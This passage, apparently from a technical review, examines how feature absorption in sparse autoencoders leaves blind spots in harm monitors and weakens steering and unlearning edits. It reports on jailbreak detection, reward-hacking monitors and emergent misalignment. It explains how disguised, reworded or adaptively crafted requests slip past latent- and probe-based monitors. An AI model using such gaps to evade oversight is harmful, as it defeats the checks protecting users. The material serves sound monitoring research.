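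The procedure below combines published tests to find out why a particular harm latent misses cases. No published study appears to have run the full procedure on a harm latent, and the test thresholds would need checking.

1. **Label the cases by kind of harm.** Collect texts about poisoning, fraud, arson and so on, and pair each with a harmless text that uses similar words. People who do not know the intended labels should check them, as in the study by Liga and colleagues. Set aside several kinds for the last step.
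2. **Compute recall for each kind.** Suppose the latent catches 90 per cent of fraud, 85 per cent of arson and 10 per cent of poisoning. With equal numbers of texts, its overall recall is about 62 per cent, which hides a nearly complete failure on poisoning. Also insert the latent's strongest trigger words into harmless texts and paraphrase the harmful texts it catches, as Ma and colleagues did.
3. **Keep the misses that a probe catches.** Train the probe on the model's activations, and run it on the SAE's reconstructions too. A *k*-sparse probe shows whether a few latents together cover the missing cases.
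4. **Look for one other latent that carries the probe direction.** It should fire on the missed texts and supply a substantial part of the harm direction, measured as in the projection metric.
5. **Ablate that latent with and without the probe direction.** Ask the model whether the text is harmful, measure its preference for the correct answer, and run the same two ablations that Chanin and colleagues ran for "short".
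6. **Repeat on unseen kinds of harm.** Use the kinds set aside at the start, without choosing a new harm latent or retraining the probe. Liga and colleagues found that components looked more specialised on the examples used to select them than on new ones.

The results point to different causes:

| Outcome | Most likely cause |
|---|---|
| The latent misses one kind of harm, another latent supplies the probe direction, and ablating that latent matters much less once the direction is removed | Absorption |
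| No single latent covers most kinds, but a few together nearly match the probe | Feature splitting |
| The missed kind has no latent of its own, and the harm latent's encoder and decoder both contain parts of related concepts | Feature hedging |
| Misses occur across many kinds, unrelated latents are also mixed, and decoder columns overlap unusually strongly | L0 too low |
| Trigger words activate the latent in harmless texts, and paraphrases silence it in harmful ones | A label broader than the latent |
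| The probe detects harm in the activation but not in the reconstruction | Information not reconstructed |
| A probe trained on some kinds of harm fails on others, even with matched wording | No single harm concept |

A latent can have several of these problems at once. For example, a latent labeled "harm" might track only violence, and might also fail to fire on stabbings because a more specific latent absorbs them. The audit should then find absorption within violence and a misleading label for other kinds of harm.

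The ablation step is harder to interpret for harm than for spelling. A model can classify poisoning as harmful using only information specific to poisoning, without the general harm direction. Ablating a poisoning latent may therefore still change the answer after the researcher removes the probe direction from the latent's decoder column. The useful measure is how much this removal shrinks the effect, compared with removing a random direction of the same size.

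A negative result does not rule out absorption, because the limits of the ablation metric also apply here. If several latents share the harm direction, the researcher can ablate them together. If the model has already moved the information to another position, testing an SAE from an earlier layer helps, though that SAE may miss different cases.

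## What the gaps do to a monitor built on one latent

A monitor built on a harm latent raises an alarm whenever the latent's strength passes a threshold. If full absorption stops the latent from firing on poisoning, and a user asks the model how to poison a neighbour, the latent's strength is zero, as it is on a harmless request. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because a threshold low enough to flag this request would flag every text.

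Partial absorption leaves more to work with. In the toy SAE that Chanin and colleagues trained, the parent's latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1 when the child was also present. A threshold of 0.5 would miss that input, but a threshold of 0.1 would catch it. The cost is false alarms. Take an invented service with a million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful and 600 of those are about poisoning. Assume that the latent exceeds 0.5 on 0.1 per cent of harmless prompts and exceeds 0.1 on 2 per cent of them:

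| Threshold | Poisoning caught | Other harm caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 of 600 | 400 of 400 | about 1,000 | 29% |
| 0.1 | 600 of 600 | 400 of 400 | about 20,000 | 5% |

Even the lower threshold would miss some cases. In the same toy SAE, the latent fell to zero when the parent feature was present at a strength of 0.75.

### Misses that cluster

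Absorption concentrates a latent's misses in particular kinds of harm, so the latent's recall depends on how common those kinds are. Suppose a harm latent catches every kind of harm except poisoning. Its recall is 80 per cent on a test set where poisoning makes up 20 per cent of the harmful texts. With the same threshold, its recall falls to 40 per cent in real traffic if poisoning makes up 60 per cent of the harmful requests.

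Clustering also matters when one person tries repeatedly. If a monitor with 80 per cent recall missed requests at random, ten poisoning requests in a row would have about a one in ten million chance of all getting past it. With an absorbed latent, all ten get past, so a user who finds the gap by accident can keep using it.

An audit that computes recall separately for each kind of harm will expose such a gap, but only if it includes the kind being missed. A wider SAE may make the gaps worse. Tian and colleagues found that, across seven varieties of SAE, the average latent fired less reliably on texts similar to its own examples as the SAEs got wider.

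### One token or the whole prompt

A latent has a separate strength at every token, so a monitor must either read one token or combine several. In the question "How could I poison my neighbour and get away with it?", the poisoning latent may fire in place of the harm latent at "poison". The harm latent may still fire at "get away with it", where there may be no more specific latent to replace it. A monitor that uses the harm latent's highest strength anywhere in the prompt would then catch the request, while one that reads only "poison" would miss it. Reading only the last token is also risky, because the model may have carried both the poisoning and harm features there, and the poisoning latent may again fire in place of the harm latent.

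If the harm latent had an independent 40 per cent chance of firing on each of five relevant tokens, it would fire at least once in 92 per cent of prompts. But tokens in one prompt are not independent, and if a whole text is about poisoning, the latent may not fire on any token. Taking the maximum over tokens also creates more chances for a false alarm. A latent that fires wrongly on one token in a thousand would raise a false alarm on about 63 per cent of harmless thousand-token prompts.

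Trained probes also work better when they read more of the prompt. *Before the Last Token* (2026) tested probes that read only the final token. They caught most plain harmful requests but missed many that were disguised in jailbreaks, which are texts designed to make a model answer what it would otherwise refuse. Simple models that followed the activations across the whole prompt caught most of the missed requests, with no additional training data. Giving the final-token probe more capacity did not reliably help, so the main problem was that it read only the final token.

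Disguising a request can change how latents respond to it. In *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, Mei and Ma (2026) added irrelevant context, format wrappers and small edits to 1,000 prompts and measured the response of latents in 27 SAEs. In all 27, added context and wrappers caused larger recurring changes than local edits to words or punctuation. A harm latent's recall on plain requests is therefore a poor guide to its recall on the same requests inside a role-play story, with or without absorption.

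### Google DeepMind's test on harmful intent

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether SAEs could help detect harmful intent in user prompts. They expected SAEs to do best on unfamiliar prompts, reasoning that a probe restricted to a few meaningful latents should be less likely to learn accidental patterns in the training data than a dense probe (an ordinary linear probe on the full activation).

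The researchers took harmful requests from HarmBench, a collection for testing safety training, and harmless instructions from the Alpaca data set. To make the task harder, they added jailbreaks to harmful requests and placed harmful-sounding text inside harmless tasks, such as counting its words. The 4,046 training examples used four of the jailbreaks. A further 3,850 examples came from other data sets and used two new jailbreaks and two new harmless tasks. They read activations at layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B.

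The dense probe was almost perfect, with an AUC of 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. The best single latents did much worse and could not fit even the training data. Training the SAEs further on chat data produced better latents, some of which came close to the dense probe, but closed only about half of the gap overall.

Groups of latents fitted the familiar data nearly perfectly but transferred less well to the unfamiliar prompts, the opposite of what the team had predicted. It is unclear how many latents a group needed. According to the summary, about 20 were enough to fit the training data, but in the results section, five or more largely closed the gap to the dense probe.

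Smith and colleagues offer several explanations and suspect that more than one applies:

- Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts in the model, in which case even a perfect SAE would have no small set of latents for it.
- The model may use a few simple concepts that the SAE has failed to learn cleanly.
- Some of the necessary directions may be missing from the SAE altogether.
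- The SAE may represent accidental patterns just as well as the real signal, so a small group of latents has no reason to prefer the signal.

Absorption fits the second explanation, and the team mentions it elsewhere as a known flaw of SAEs. But the test does not isolate absorption, because an absorbed latent, a latent with a misleading label, and an SAE with no suitable latent could all produce the same overall score.

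Part of the gap almost certainly has a cause other than absorption. When the team trained dense probes on the SAEs' reconstructions instead of the original activations, AUROC on the unfamiliar prompts fell by 0.048 for the public SAEs and 0.039 for those with extra chat training. Absorption would leave the harm direction in the reconstruction, so these losses suggest that the SAEs discarded information.

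In the online discussion of the results, the interpretability researcher Sam Marks questioned whether the test showed much about SAEs, because he would expect even a flawless SAE to give sparse probes that generalise little better than dense ones. Another commenter suggested that the model might have its own concept of harmful intent, slightly different from the one behind the labels. A latent could track that concept and still perform worse than a probe trained on the labels. One of the Google DeepMind researchers replied that a small gap would not have worried him, but that a large one suggested the SAEs had not found the right concepts. Under each account, the single latent still missed harmful requests that were easy to detect from the model's activations, and a monitor built on it would miss them too.

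### Other comparisons between latents and probes

The result extends beyond harmful intent. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, compared SAE probes with standard classifiers on 113 data sets, with tasks ranging from logical entailment to whether a headline made the front page. SAE probes that read the last token beat the baselines on 2.2 per cent of the data sets. When the probes could use each latent's maximum over the whole prompt, they beat the baselines 19.6 per cent of the time. That fell to 8.7 per cent when the baselines could combine tokens too, so much of the apparent advantage came from reading the whole prompt.

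A latent can fail on an entire group of inputs. In one of their examples, a latent for the phrase "living room" had an AUC of 0.99 on English text. When the researchers translated the test prompts into French, its AUC fell to 0.64, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. A separate French latent might have fired instead, or the original latent may have represented only the English phrase. The person running the monitor would see the same cluster of misses in either case.

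Kantamneni and colleagues also found that SAEs with a higher L0 gave better probes, while width made little difference. The L0 result is consistent with absorption hurting the probes, since higher L0 reduces absorption in the spelling experiments. The width result fits less well, because absorption grew with width in those experiments. However, most of Kantamneni and colleagues' probes combined several latents, which could hide a gap in any one of them.

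Anthropic's results from 2024 were more favourable to SAEs. In *Using Dictionary Learning Features as Classifiers*, Bricken, Marcus and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful prompts about biological weapons. On synthetic data, classifiers that used each latent's maximum over the prompt matched or slightly beat those that used raw activations. On prompts that were translated into other languages or encoded, the SAE classifier reached an AUROC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for raw activations. Raw activations did slightly better on human-written prompts. The researchers describe the work as preliminary, and they trained their SAEs on extra biology text, which a general-purpose SAE would lack.

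These classifiers used many latents. The researchers also built small decision trees that were easier to read but less accurate. One tree used three latents, which responded to dangerous pathogens, airborne spread, and keeping a pathogen alive. Together they captured the danger more precisely than a single broad latent could.

More recent SAE monitors that did well also combined latents or detected narrower concepts:

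- Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* reports that probes on SAE latents now detect personal information for the Japanese company's AI agents. They transferred from synthetic training data to real data much better than other probes. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, and personal information has clearer boundaries than harm.
- *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) used SAE latents to recognise models trained to exploit flaws in how a task is scored. The method compressed the latents into 2, 64 or 256 numbers before classifying them. Accuracy rose with the count in most layers, which suggests that no one or two directions carried the whole signal.
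- In *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), a monitor built on SAE latents had a perfect AUC on a simple grammar task, although it still raised false alarms on 1 per cent of the negative examples. That rate rose to 3 per cent with new content and to 4 per cent with new sentence frames.

None of these results supports reliance on a single broad harm latent.

### What laboratories deploy

Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both published accounts of monitors that use trained classifiers. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes research behind the probes that now check whether Gemini users are asking for help with cyberattacks. A probe adds little computation because the model has already computed the activations. The main difficulty was long prompts. A probe that averages over all tokens can dilute a short harmful passage, and one that weights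 tokens by learned attention raised too many false alarms. Probes that used the highest token score, or the highest average over a window of about ten tokens, did better.

They also tested a cascade in which the probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to a language model. The cascade made fewer errors than the language model alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, but it did little to stop attackers who adapted their prompts to the monitor.

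Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines separate language-model classifiers with a linear probe that reads Claude Sonnet 4's activations across all layers. The paper reports that the combination improves robustness and reduces costs. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that the company started with a very broad biology classifier for Claude Fable 5, released later in 2026, and later refined it. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* describes the false alarms that this caution caused.

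When a monitor built on an absorbed latent misses a poisoning request, nobody gets an alert, so the developer is unlikely to notice the gap through ordinary use. The errors of a deliberately broad classifier are mostly visible, because users complain when it blocks harmless work.

### Watching a group of latents

If the poisoning latent fires whenever the harm latent doesn't, a monitor could check both. This should work well against absorption, because *From Correlation to Cause* points out that an "either one" rule helps when two monitors miss different cases, and absorption makes the two latents do that. The developer still has to find the absorbing latents, and there may be hundreds of them for a concept as broad as harm, so a rare kind of harm that nobody looked for stays unmonitored.

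The other cost is false alarms. If 50 latents each fire wrongly on 1 per cent of harmless prompts, and do so independently, at least one fires on about 39 per cent of them. Aswal and Hudelot (2025), in *LLMSymGuard*, ran into this problem with 134 latents from an SAE for the chat version of Llama 3.2 1B. They tested several rules on indirect requests for harmful help and on safe prompts:

| Rule | Harmful prompts flagged | Safe prompts flagged |
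|---|---|---|
| Any latent fires | 92.8% | 91.2% |
| At least eight firings in the prompt | 82.8% | 41.2% |
| At least eight latents fire on the same token | 78.8% | 21.6% |

The "any latent" rule was almost useless, since it flagged nearly everything. Requiring agreement among eight latents removed most of the false alarms but also missed more harmful prompts. It could also bring back the absorption problem, because an SAE that represents poisoning with one latent instead of several will produce fewer votes. These figures come from a very small model and an SAE on its first layer, using the best settings the researchers found for each rule. A later layer or a larger model might do better.

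A classifier trained on the group can give each latent its own weight instead of using a fixed vote. Like any probe, it needs labels, and its weights can fail when the context changes. Mei and Ma trained such classifiers on harmful and harmless prompts for Gemma 3 4B and Llama 3.1 8B, then changed the context and formatting. Twenty latents that changed consistently accounted for 43 per cent of the total change in the latents' contributions in Gemma and 56 per cent in Llama. A developer could examine those latents to predict which prompts would fool the classifier, which is harder with a dense probe.

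A group of latents fitted to match a probe may still use different information from the probe. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) selected SAE latents to reproduce the output of a published probe for reward hacking in code. Removing those latents changed the predictions made from the SAE's reconstruction but hardly changed the original probe's predictions, so most of the signal the probe used lay outside those latents.

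### Training a probe

A linear probe avoids absorption because its training has no sparsity penalty to reward it for not firing on poisoning, and training on labelled poisoning examples directly penalises it for missing them. It takes little compute to run and needs no SAE. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a probe for harmful requests kept similar accuracy on two successors of the model it was trained on, although the safety direction had rotated by as much as 35 degrees. A developer may therefore not need to train a new probe from scratch for each new version of a model.

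Probes need labelled examples and may miss kinds of harm that the labels leave out. A probe trained on violence and fraud may fail on poisoning for reasons unrelated to absorption. In the same paper, a threshold chosen on one data set did not transfer to another, and the probes flagged 29 to 42 per cent of harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

Google DeepMind's 0.999 also looks unusually good compared with results on a harder test. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026), in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour*, tested activation monitors on 15 chat models. On familiar kinds of prompt, every monitor had an AUROC of at least 0.998. The researchers then reworded harmful requests to look innocent and harmless ones to look alarming. On these prompts, a linear probe trained on 2,000 examples of each class fell to 0.81, about the same as a text classifier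 with no access to the model's activations.

They also set each monitor to flag as many harmless prompts as the model refused. At that level, the linear probe caught about 32 per cent of the harmful prompts, the same share that the model refused. A different monitor, placed just before the model's reply, caught 44 per cent, but it largely tracked whether the model was about to refuse, so it is least useful when a jailbreak has made the model comply. A probe therefore removes the blind spot that absorption creates but does not guarantee good recall on disguised requests.

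### Reading the decoder direction

A third option is for the monitor to ignore the harm latent's encoder and project the activation *x* onto the latent's decoder column, computing x · d₁. In the two-feature proof, d₁ is the harm direction f₁, and the poisoning direction is at right angles to it, so the projection is 1 on every harmful text, whether or not the text is about poisoning.

The projection also has an advantage over watching both latents. Suppose an occasional text contains the poisoning feature without harm, such as a chemistry exam question. With full absorption, the three monitors respond as follows:

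| Text | Activation | Harm latent | Either latent | Projection on d₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arson | f₁ | fires | alarm | 1 |
| Poisoning a neighbour | f₁ + f₂ | silent | alarm | 1 |
| Chemistry exam question | f₂ | silent | false alarm | 0 |
| Cake recipe | 0 | silent | no alarm | 0 |

Real directions overlap, which makes the projection noisier. If s₁ is the strength of harm in a text, sⱼ the strength of each other feature and θⱼ the angle between that feature's direction and d₁, then:

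x · d₁ = s₁ + Σ sⱼ cos θⱼ

In 2,500 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, positive or negative. A hundred other features, each at strength 1, would together add noise of about 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, about 0.6 per cent of harmless tokens would exceed it by chance, or about three in a 500-token prompt. A monitor that took the maximum over the prompt would therefore need a higher threshold, or would need to average over neighbouring tokens, as Kramár and colleagues did.

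Features related to harm probably overlap with the harm direction more than random features do, so medicine, police work and crime fiction could raise the projection on texts that pose no danger. The encoder can learn to subtract this overlap, and a monitor that bypasses the encoder loses that useful correction along with the one that causes absorption. The method also depends on a decoder column that represents harm without other concepts mixed in. Absorption leaves the parent's column intact in the toy model, but feature hedging can mix other concepts into it, and the column of a mislabeled latent may represent something other than harm.

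The closest evidence on harm comes from Latent Guard, a monitor that Mishra and colleagues tested. It compares an activation with the average harmful and average harmless activations, so it too reads a direction without an SAE encoder. In its published form, its median AUROC on the reworded prompts was only 0.62. A monitor that reads a harm direction from the full activation can therefore still do poorly on reworded prompts. Latent Guard's direction comes from labelled prompts instead of an SAE, so a harm latent's decoder column might do better or worse.

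Projection needs fewer labels than a probe because the SAE supplies the direction, but it still needs some to check that the direction tracks harm and to set the threshold. A developer with thousands of labelled examples could train a probe instead, so projection is most attractive when labels are scarce and a suitable latent is already available.

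## What the gaps do to an edit made through one latent

Unlike a monitor, which only reads the model's activations, an edit changes them. People edit through SAE latents in several ways, and absorption ruins some of these edits but hardly affects others.

### Edits on an absorbed input

In the two-feature model with full absorption, a poisoning text has the activation x = f₁ + f₂, where f₁ is harm and f₂ is poisoning. The harm latent, whose decoder column is d₁ = f₁, has strength 0 on this text. The poisoning latent, whose column is d₂ = f₁ + f₂, has strength 1.

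Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, set out a common recipe for an edit, which they take from Templeton and colleagues. It computes the strengths of all latents, replaces one of them, decodes the result, and adds back whatever the SAE had failed to reconstruct. If the edit moves latent *i* from strength zᵢ to a new strength *c*, everything else cancels and the new activation is:

x′ = x + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

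Three edits of this kind have the following effects on the poisoning text:

- Zeroing the harm latent replaces 0 with 0, so the activation stays at f₁ + f₂.
- Zeroing the poisoning latent subtracts all of d₂, so the activation falls to 0 and the model loses both concepts.
- Clamping the harm latent to *c* gives (1 + c)f₁ + f₂. Without absorption the latent would have started at 1, and the same clamp would have given the intended cf₁ + f₂.

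Two other edits don't depend on the latent's strength. Adding αd₁ gives (1 + α)f₁ + f₂, with or without absorption. Projecting out d₁ subtracts (x · d₁)d₁, the activation's whole component along that column, and leaves only f₂.

The table compares these edits on four texts for an SAE with no separate latent for arson. It includes a clamp that acts only where the harm latent fires.

| Edit | Arson | Poisoning, no absorption | Poisoning, absorbed | Harmless text |
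|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | f₁ | f₁ + f₂ | f₁ + f₂ | 0 |
| Zero the harm latent | 0 | f₂ | f₁ + f₂ | 0 |
| Zero the poisoning latent | f₁ | f₁ | 0 | 0 |
| Clamp the harm latent to c everywhere | cf₁ | cf₁ + f₂ | (1 + c)f₁ + f₂ | cf₁ |
| Clamp the harm latent to c where it fires | cf₁ | cf₁ + f₂ | f₁ + f₂ | 0 |
| Add αd₁ | (1 + α)f₁ | (1 + α)f₁ + f₂ | (1 + α)f₁ + f₂ | αf₁ |
| Project out d₁ | 0 | f₂ | f₂ | 0 |

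Absorption breaks edits that depend on a latent's activation but has little effect on edits that use only the harm latent's decoder direction. But adding αd₁ changes harmless texts as much as harmful ones.

*Many Are My Names* (2026), a study of the personas a chat model can adopt, gives a similar reason for preferring steering to ablation. If several latents carry a concept, ablating one leaves the others intact, so the result understates the group's role. Steering, which pushes the activation along one latent's direction, still has an effect.

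A developer who zeroes the poisoning latent to make a model forget about poisons could also delete the signal that poisoning is harmful, and the model's refusals may depend on that signal. In the toy model, the developer can avoid this by subtracting only f₂, the part of d₂ at right angles to d₁, which leaves f₁ in place.

Chanin and colleagues used the same operation when they tested the latent for "short". Their result is direct evidence from a real language model that an edit through an absorbing latent also removes the parent concept, although the parent concept in their test was a first letter.

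### Removing harm and amplifying it

Under absorption, a clamp to *c* overshoots by one unit of harm, so its relative error grows as *c* shrinks. Templeton and colleagues clamped the scam-email latent to ten times its observed maximum. If that maximum is 1, absorption would turn a strength of 10 into at most 11, which would be hard to notice. At *c* = 0, the clamp is meant to remove all the harm but leaves all of it in place. Experiments that amplify a concept are therefore a poor test of whether the same latent can remove it.

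Under partial absorption, the poisoning latent carries a share δ of the harm direction, so zeroing the harm latent leaves δf₁ + f₂. In the toy SAE whose parent latent fired at 0.22 instead of 1, zeroing that latent would leave about 78 per cent of the parent feature. Clamping the harm latent to −δ would remove the harm exactly, but δ can differ between kinds of harm, and the same clamp would push an arson text to −δf₁.

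This matters for unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge or a concept from a trained model. Jørgensen and Hansen list several attempts to do this with SAEs, including work by Farrell, Lau and Conmy in 2024. If such a method clamps a harm latent to −1 wherever it fires, it will change the arson text but leave the poisoning text unchanged, because absorption keeps the latent from firing there. If it clamps the latent to −1 on every text, it removes the harm from the poisoning text exactly, but it also moves arson and harmless texts to −f₁.

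Familiar kinds of harm are the most prone to absorption, so an unlearning method that zeroes a broad harm latent could remove obscure harms and leave familiar ones in place. This is a prediction from the toy model, and testing it would require scoring each kind of harm separately.

### Where the toy result may fail

In the toy model, the harm and poisoning directions are at right angles. If they instead have a cosine of 0.3, projecting out harm also removes a small part of poisoning, reducing its length from 1 to 0.95. The edit would also change a harmless medical text whose activation has a cosine of 0.3 with the harm direction, removing a component that the model might need.

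An inaccurate decoder column causes more trouble. If d₁ has a cosine of *q* with the model's true harm direction, projecting out d₁ leaves 1 − q² of the harm component along that direction. That is 19 per cent at a cosine of 0.9 and 51 per cent at 0.7. Feature hedging and misleading labels can both produce such a column.

Later layers can also undo an edit. Projecting out the harm direction leaves the poisoning feature in place, and later layers may use that feature to write the harm direction again. An edit at a single token can come too late if the model has already copied the information to other tokens, as in the spelling experiments. Editing every token in a layer can remove those copies, but only if they still use the same direction.

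The model's response need not be proportional to the edit either. A large α can push activations far outside their normal range, so a failed or incoherent result may be due to the size of the edit rather than the choice of direction. *Many Are My Names* acknowledges this limit and uses steering to judge only the direction and consistency of an effect, not its size.

### Latents that read and latents that write

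The algebra also assumes that adding d₁ makes the model behave as if more harm were present. For many latents, the matching assumption is wrong. Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish latents that respond to a pattern in the input from latents that change the output in a recognisable way. They gave each latent two scores, both of which use the 20 tokens that its decoder column most promotes when projected onto the model's vocabulary:

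- The input score is the share of the latent's top-activating tokens that appear among those 20.
- The output score measures how much the best-ranked of the 20 gains in rank and probability when the researchers strongly amplify the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience,".

In a test of 100 random latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, input scores were high in early layers, output scores were high in late ones, and few latents scored well on both. One latent in layer 8 fired on the word "primary" and had an input score of 0.82, but amplifying it either did nothing useful or made the model repeat the word "school". A latent in layer 22 had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and amplifying it produced fluent sentences about hair.

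A harm latent could therefore be a good detector but a poor way to control the model, or the reverse, even without absorption. The amplification in this study adds to the latent's strength whether or not the latent is active, so the results do not depend on the latent's recall.

Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared detection and steering on a larger scale in *AxBench*. They took concepts from the labels of Gemma Scope latents, 500 for each of two layers in Gemma 2 2B and 9B. To detect a concept, they applied the latent's encoder to labelled texts. To steer, they added the latent's decoder column to the activations. A language model then rated the steered output from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria, which were expressing the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so one very low rating pulls it down sharply.

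| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0–2) |
|---|---|---|
| SAE latent picked by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent picked for detection on labelled texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

Choosing latents that detected their concept better greatly improved detection but made steering slightly worse. This fits the algebra, since gaps in the encoder should not affect an edit that uses only the decoder. It is only weak support, because Wu and colleagues did not measure absorption, and a poorly labelled latent would also detect and steer badly. They attribute part of the SAEs' poor performance to labels that favour single words over broader ideas.

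Arad and colleagues later narrowed the gap by keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1. The average steering score in layer 20 of the 9B model rose from 0.293 to 0.546, close to the 0.602 that Wu and colleagues reported for LoRA at that layer. In layer 31, it rose from 0.387 to 0.470. The choice of latent therefore matters, but these gains don't show how much absorption contributed to the earlier failures.

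Jørgensen and Hansen instead matched latents to the tags that users had given posts on 11 Stack Exchange forums. Steering with latents from several of the forums performed about as well as LoRA, but not as well as prompting. They scored the matches with a version of F1 that penalised false alarms heavily and tolerated many misses, and found that this setting helped a great deal. Latents with gaps could therefore be selected and still steer well, as the algebra would suggest. SAEs with a low L0 also steered about as well as those with a high L0. Absorption varied strongly with L0 in the spelling experiments, so this result is also consistent with absorption having little effect on amplification. They did not include general harm among their concepts or test removal.

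*What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) tests how well a latent's statistical link to an answer predicts the effect of editing that latent. In one example, Gemma 2 9B assigned a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent that a statistical method ranked first barely changed this probability, while ablating the one ranked 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though that edit was only a quarter as large.

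They compared two ways to predict such effects across four combinations of model and SAE: a linear probe fitted to the latents' activations, and the model's gradient, which measures how quickly the output changes as each part of the activation changes. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the right direction in 91 to 97 per cent of cases and the probe in 17 to 35 per cent. This result is about SAE edits in general, not absorption.

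Guo and colleagues' method could still help to find an absorbed edit, though they did not use it this way. On a poisoning text, zeroing the harm latent changes nothing, so its predicted effect is zero. The gradient along d₁ could still be large, because it does not depend on the latent's strength. A zero predicted effect and a large gradient together would mean that the model's answer depends on the harm direction but that the harm latent does not control it on that text.

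### Steering with many latents

Using several latents should help when absorption has spread the harm direction among them. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, started from latents that scored well on a statistical test and added others with similar decoder columns, including some with lower scores. On one task, making a model's output less toxic, adding these latents raised the success rate of one steering method from 80.8 to 85.3 per cent in Llama 2 7B. In Gemma 2 2B, the same method's success rate hardly changed, at 73.8 per cent, while another method's rose from 71.3 to 75.5 per cent.

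Liu and colleagues credit the gains to feature splitting. Absorption could contribute, because a fully absorbing latent in the toy model has a cosine of 0.71 with the harm latent's column. But the latent for "short" had a cosine of only 0.12 with the spelling direction, so a search for close neighbours would probably miss a latent like that. When the researchers raised the number of latents from 100 to 1,500, success usually rose quickly at first and then levelled off or fell.

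CC-Delta is the strongest example of a safety edit that uses many latents. Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators*, designed it to restore a model's refusals when a jailbreak hides a harmful request. It works in four steps:

1. Run the model on a harmful request, both alone and inside a jailbreak template.
2. For each latent, compare the average strength on the request's own words in the two versions.
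3. Keep the latents that change consistently across requests, and rank them by their median change relative to its spread.
4. While the model runs, add the average change of the top latents to their strengths, multiplied by a constant, so that the activation moves back towards the undisguised request.

The researchers trained CC-Delta on 2,020 pairs from five jailbreak templates and tested it on four chat models and thirteen attacks, including attacks that reword the request. Good protection often needed tens to hundreds of latents. They compared CC-Delta with an edit that adds the average difference between whole activations, without an SAE. CC-Delta had a better trade-off between safety and usefulness on all four models. It preserved knowledge, instruction-following and fluency better in 11 of 12 comparisons and equally well in the other. Latent adversarial training, a fine-tuning defence,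 reached higher peak safety on three of the models, but its trade-off could not be adjusted afterwards.

CC-Delta is described as encoding each activation, but Assogba and colleagues show that the encoding cancels out. For a fixed choice of latents and strength, the edit adds the same vector to every activation, so no latent has to fire for it to work.

Absorption could still affect the choice of latents, which depends on their activations. Suppose 60 of 100 training requests are about poisoning and 40 about arson, and a template hides both features completely. The absorbed harm latent falls from 1 to 0 on the 40 arson requests, an average change of 0.4. The poisoning latent falls by 1 on the other 60, an average of 0.6. Together they give this vector:

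0.4f₁ + 0.6(f₁ + f₂) = f₁ + 0.6f₂

The absorbing latent supplies the harm component that the general latent missed. The harm latent alone would give 0.4f₁, which points the right way but is too short, and a larger constant could correct that. CC-Delta's ranking might leave out the harm latent because its median change is zero. The poisoning latent would then supply 0.6f₁ + 0.6f₂, which still includes the harm component.

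CC-Delta's results show that many latents together can make a useful safety edit, but Assogba and colleagues did not test for absorption, so the results don't establish that the edit works by recovering information about harm that narrower latents had absorbed. The same is true of the moral-foundations experiment, in which Yu and colleagues steered with ten latents at a time.

### A broad latent that worked

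The best counterexample to pessimism about broad latents comes from OpenAI. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied models fine-tuned on a narrow kind of bad answer, such as insecure code or wrong health advice. Such a model can start giving malicious answers to unrelated questions, which is called emergent misalignment.

The researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million latents on the middle layer of GPT-4o. They ranked the latents by how much their average strength on 44 test prompts rose after fine-tuning on bad advice. They then steered with the top 1,000 and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment while leaving at least 90 per cent of answers coherent.

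The strongest was a "toxic persona" latent, whose top examples are mostly toxic speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its decoder column at every token made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The change in the latent's strength also perfectly separated misaligned models from aligned ones across the training sets examined. The latent's strength rose clearly when only 5 per cent of the training data was bad, even though the ordinary test still found no misaligned answers at that level.

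One broad latent thus predicted and controlled a harmful change in behaviour, but it could have done both even if it failed to fire on many relevant texts. For prediction, the researchers averaged its strength over the test prompts, and that average could rise even if the latent missed some of them. For control, they added or subtracted its decoder column, which absorption mostly does not affect.

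Wang and colleagues also chose the latent from a very large pool for its effect on behaviour, and they already had misaligned models to compare. Someone who picks a harm latent by its label has neither advantage. Steering with Wang and colleagues' latent produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, so its control was narrower than its role might suggest. Their result is good evidence that a decoder direction can control a broad kind of misbehaviour, but it provides little evidence about whether the latent would activate on each instance.

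### Training against a latent

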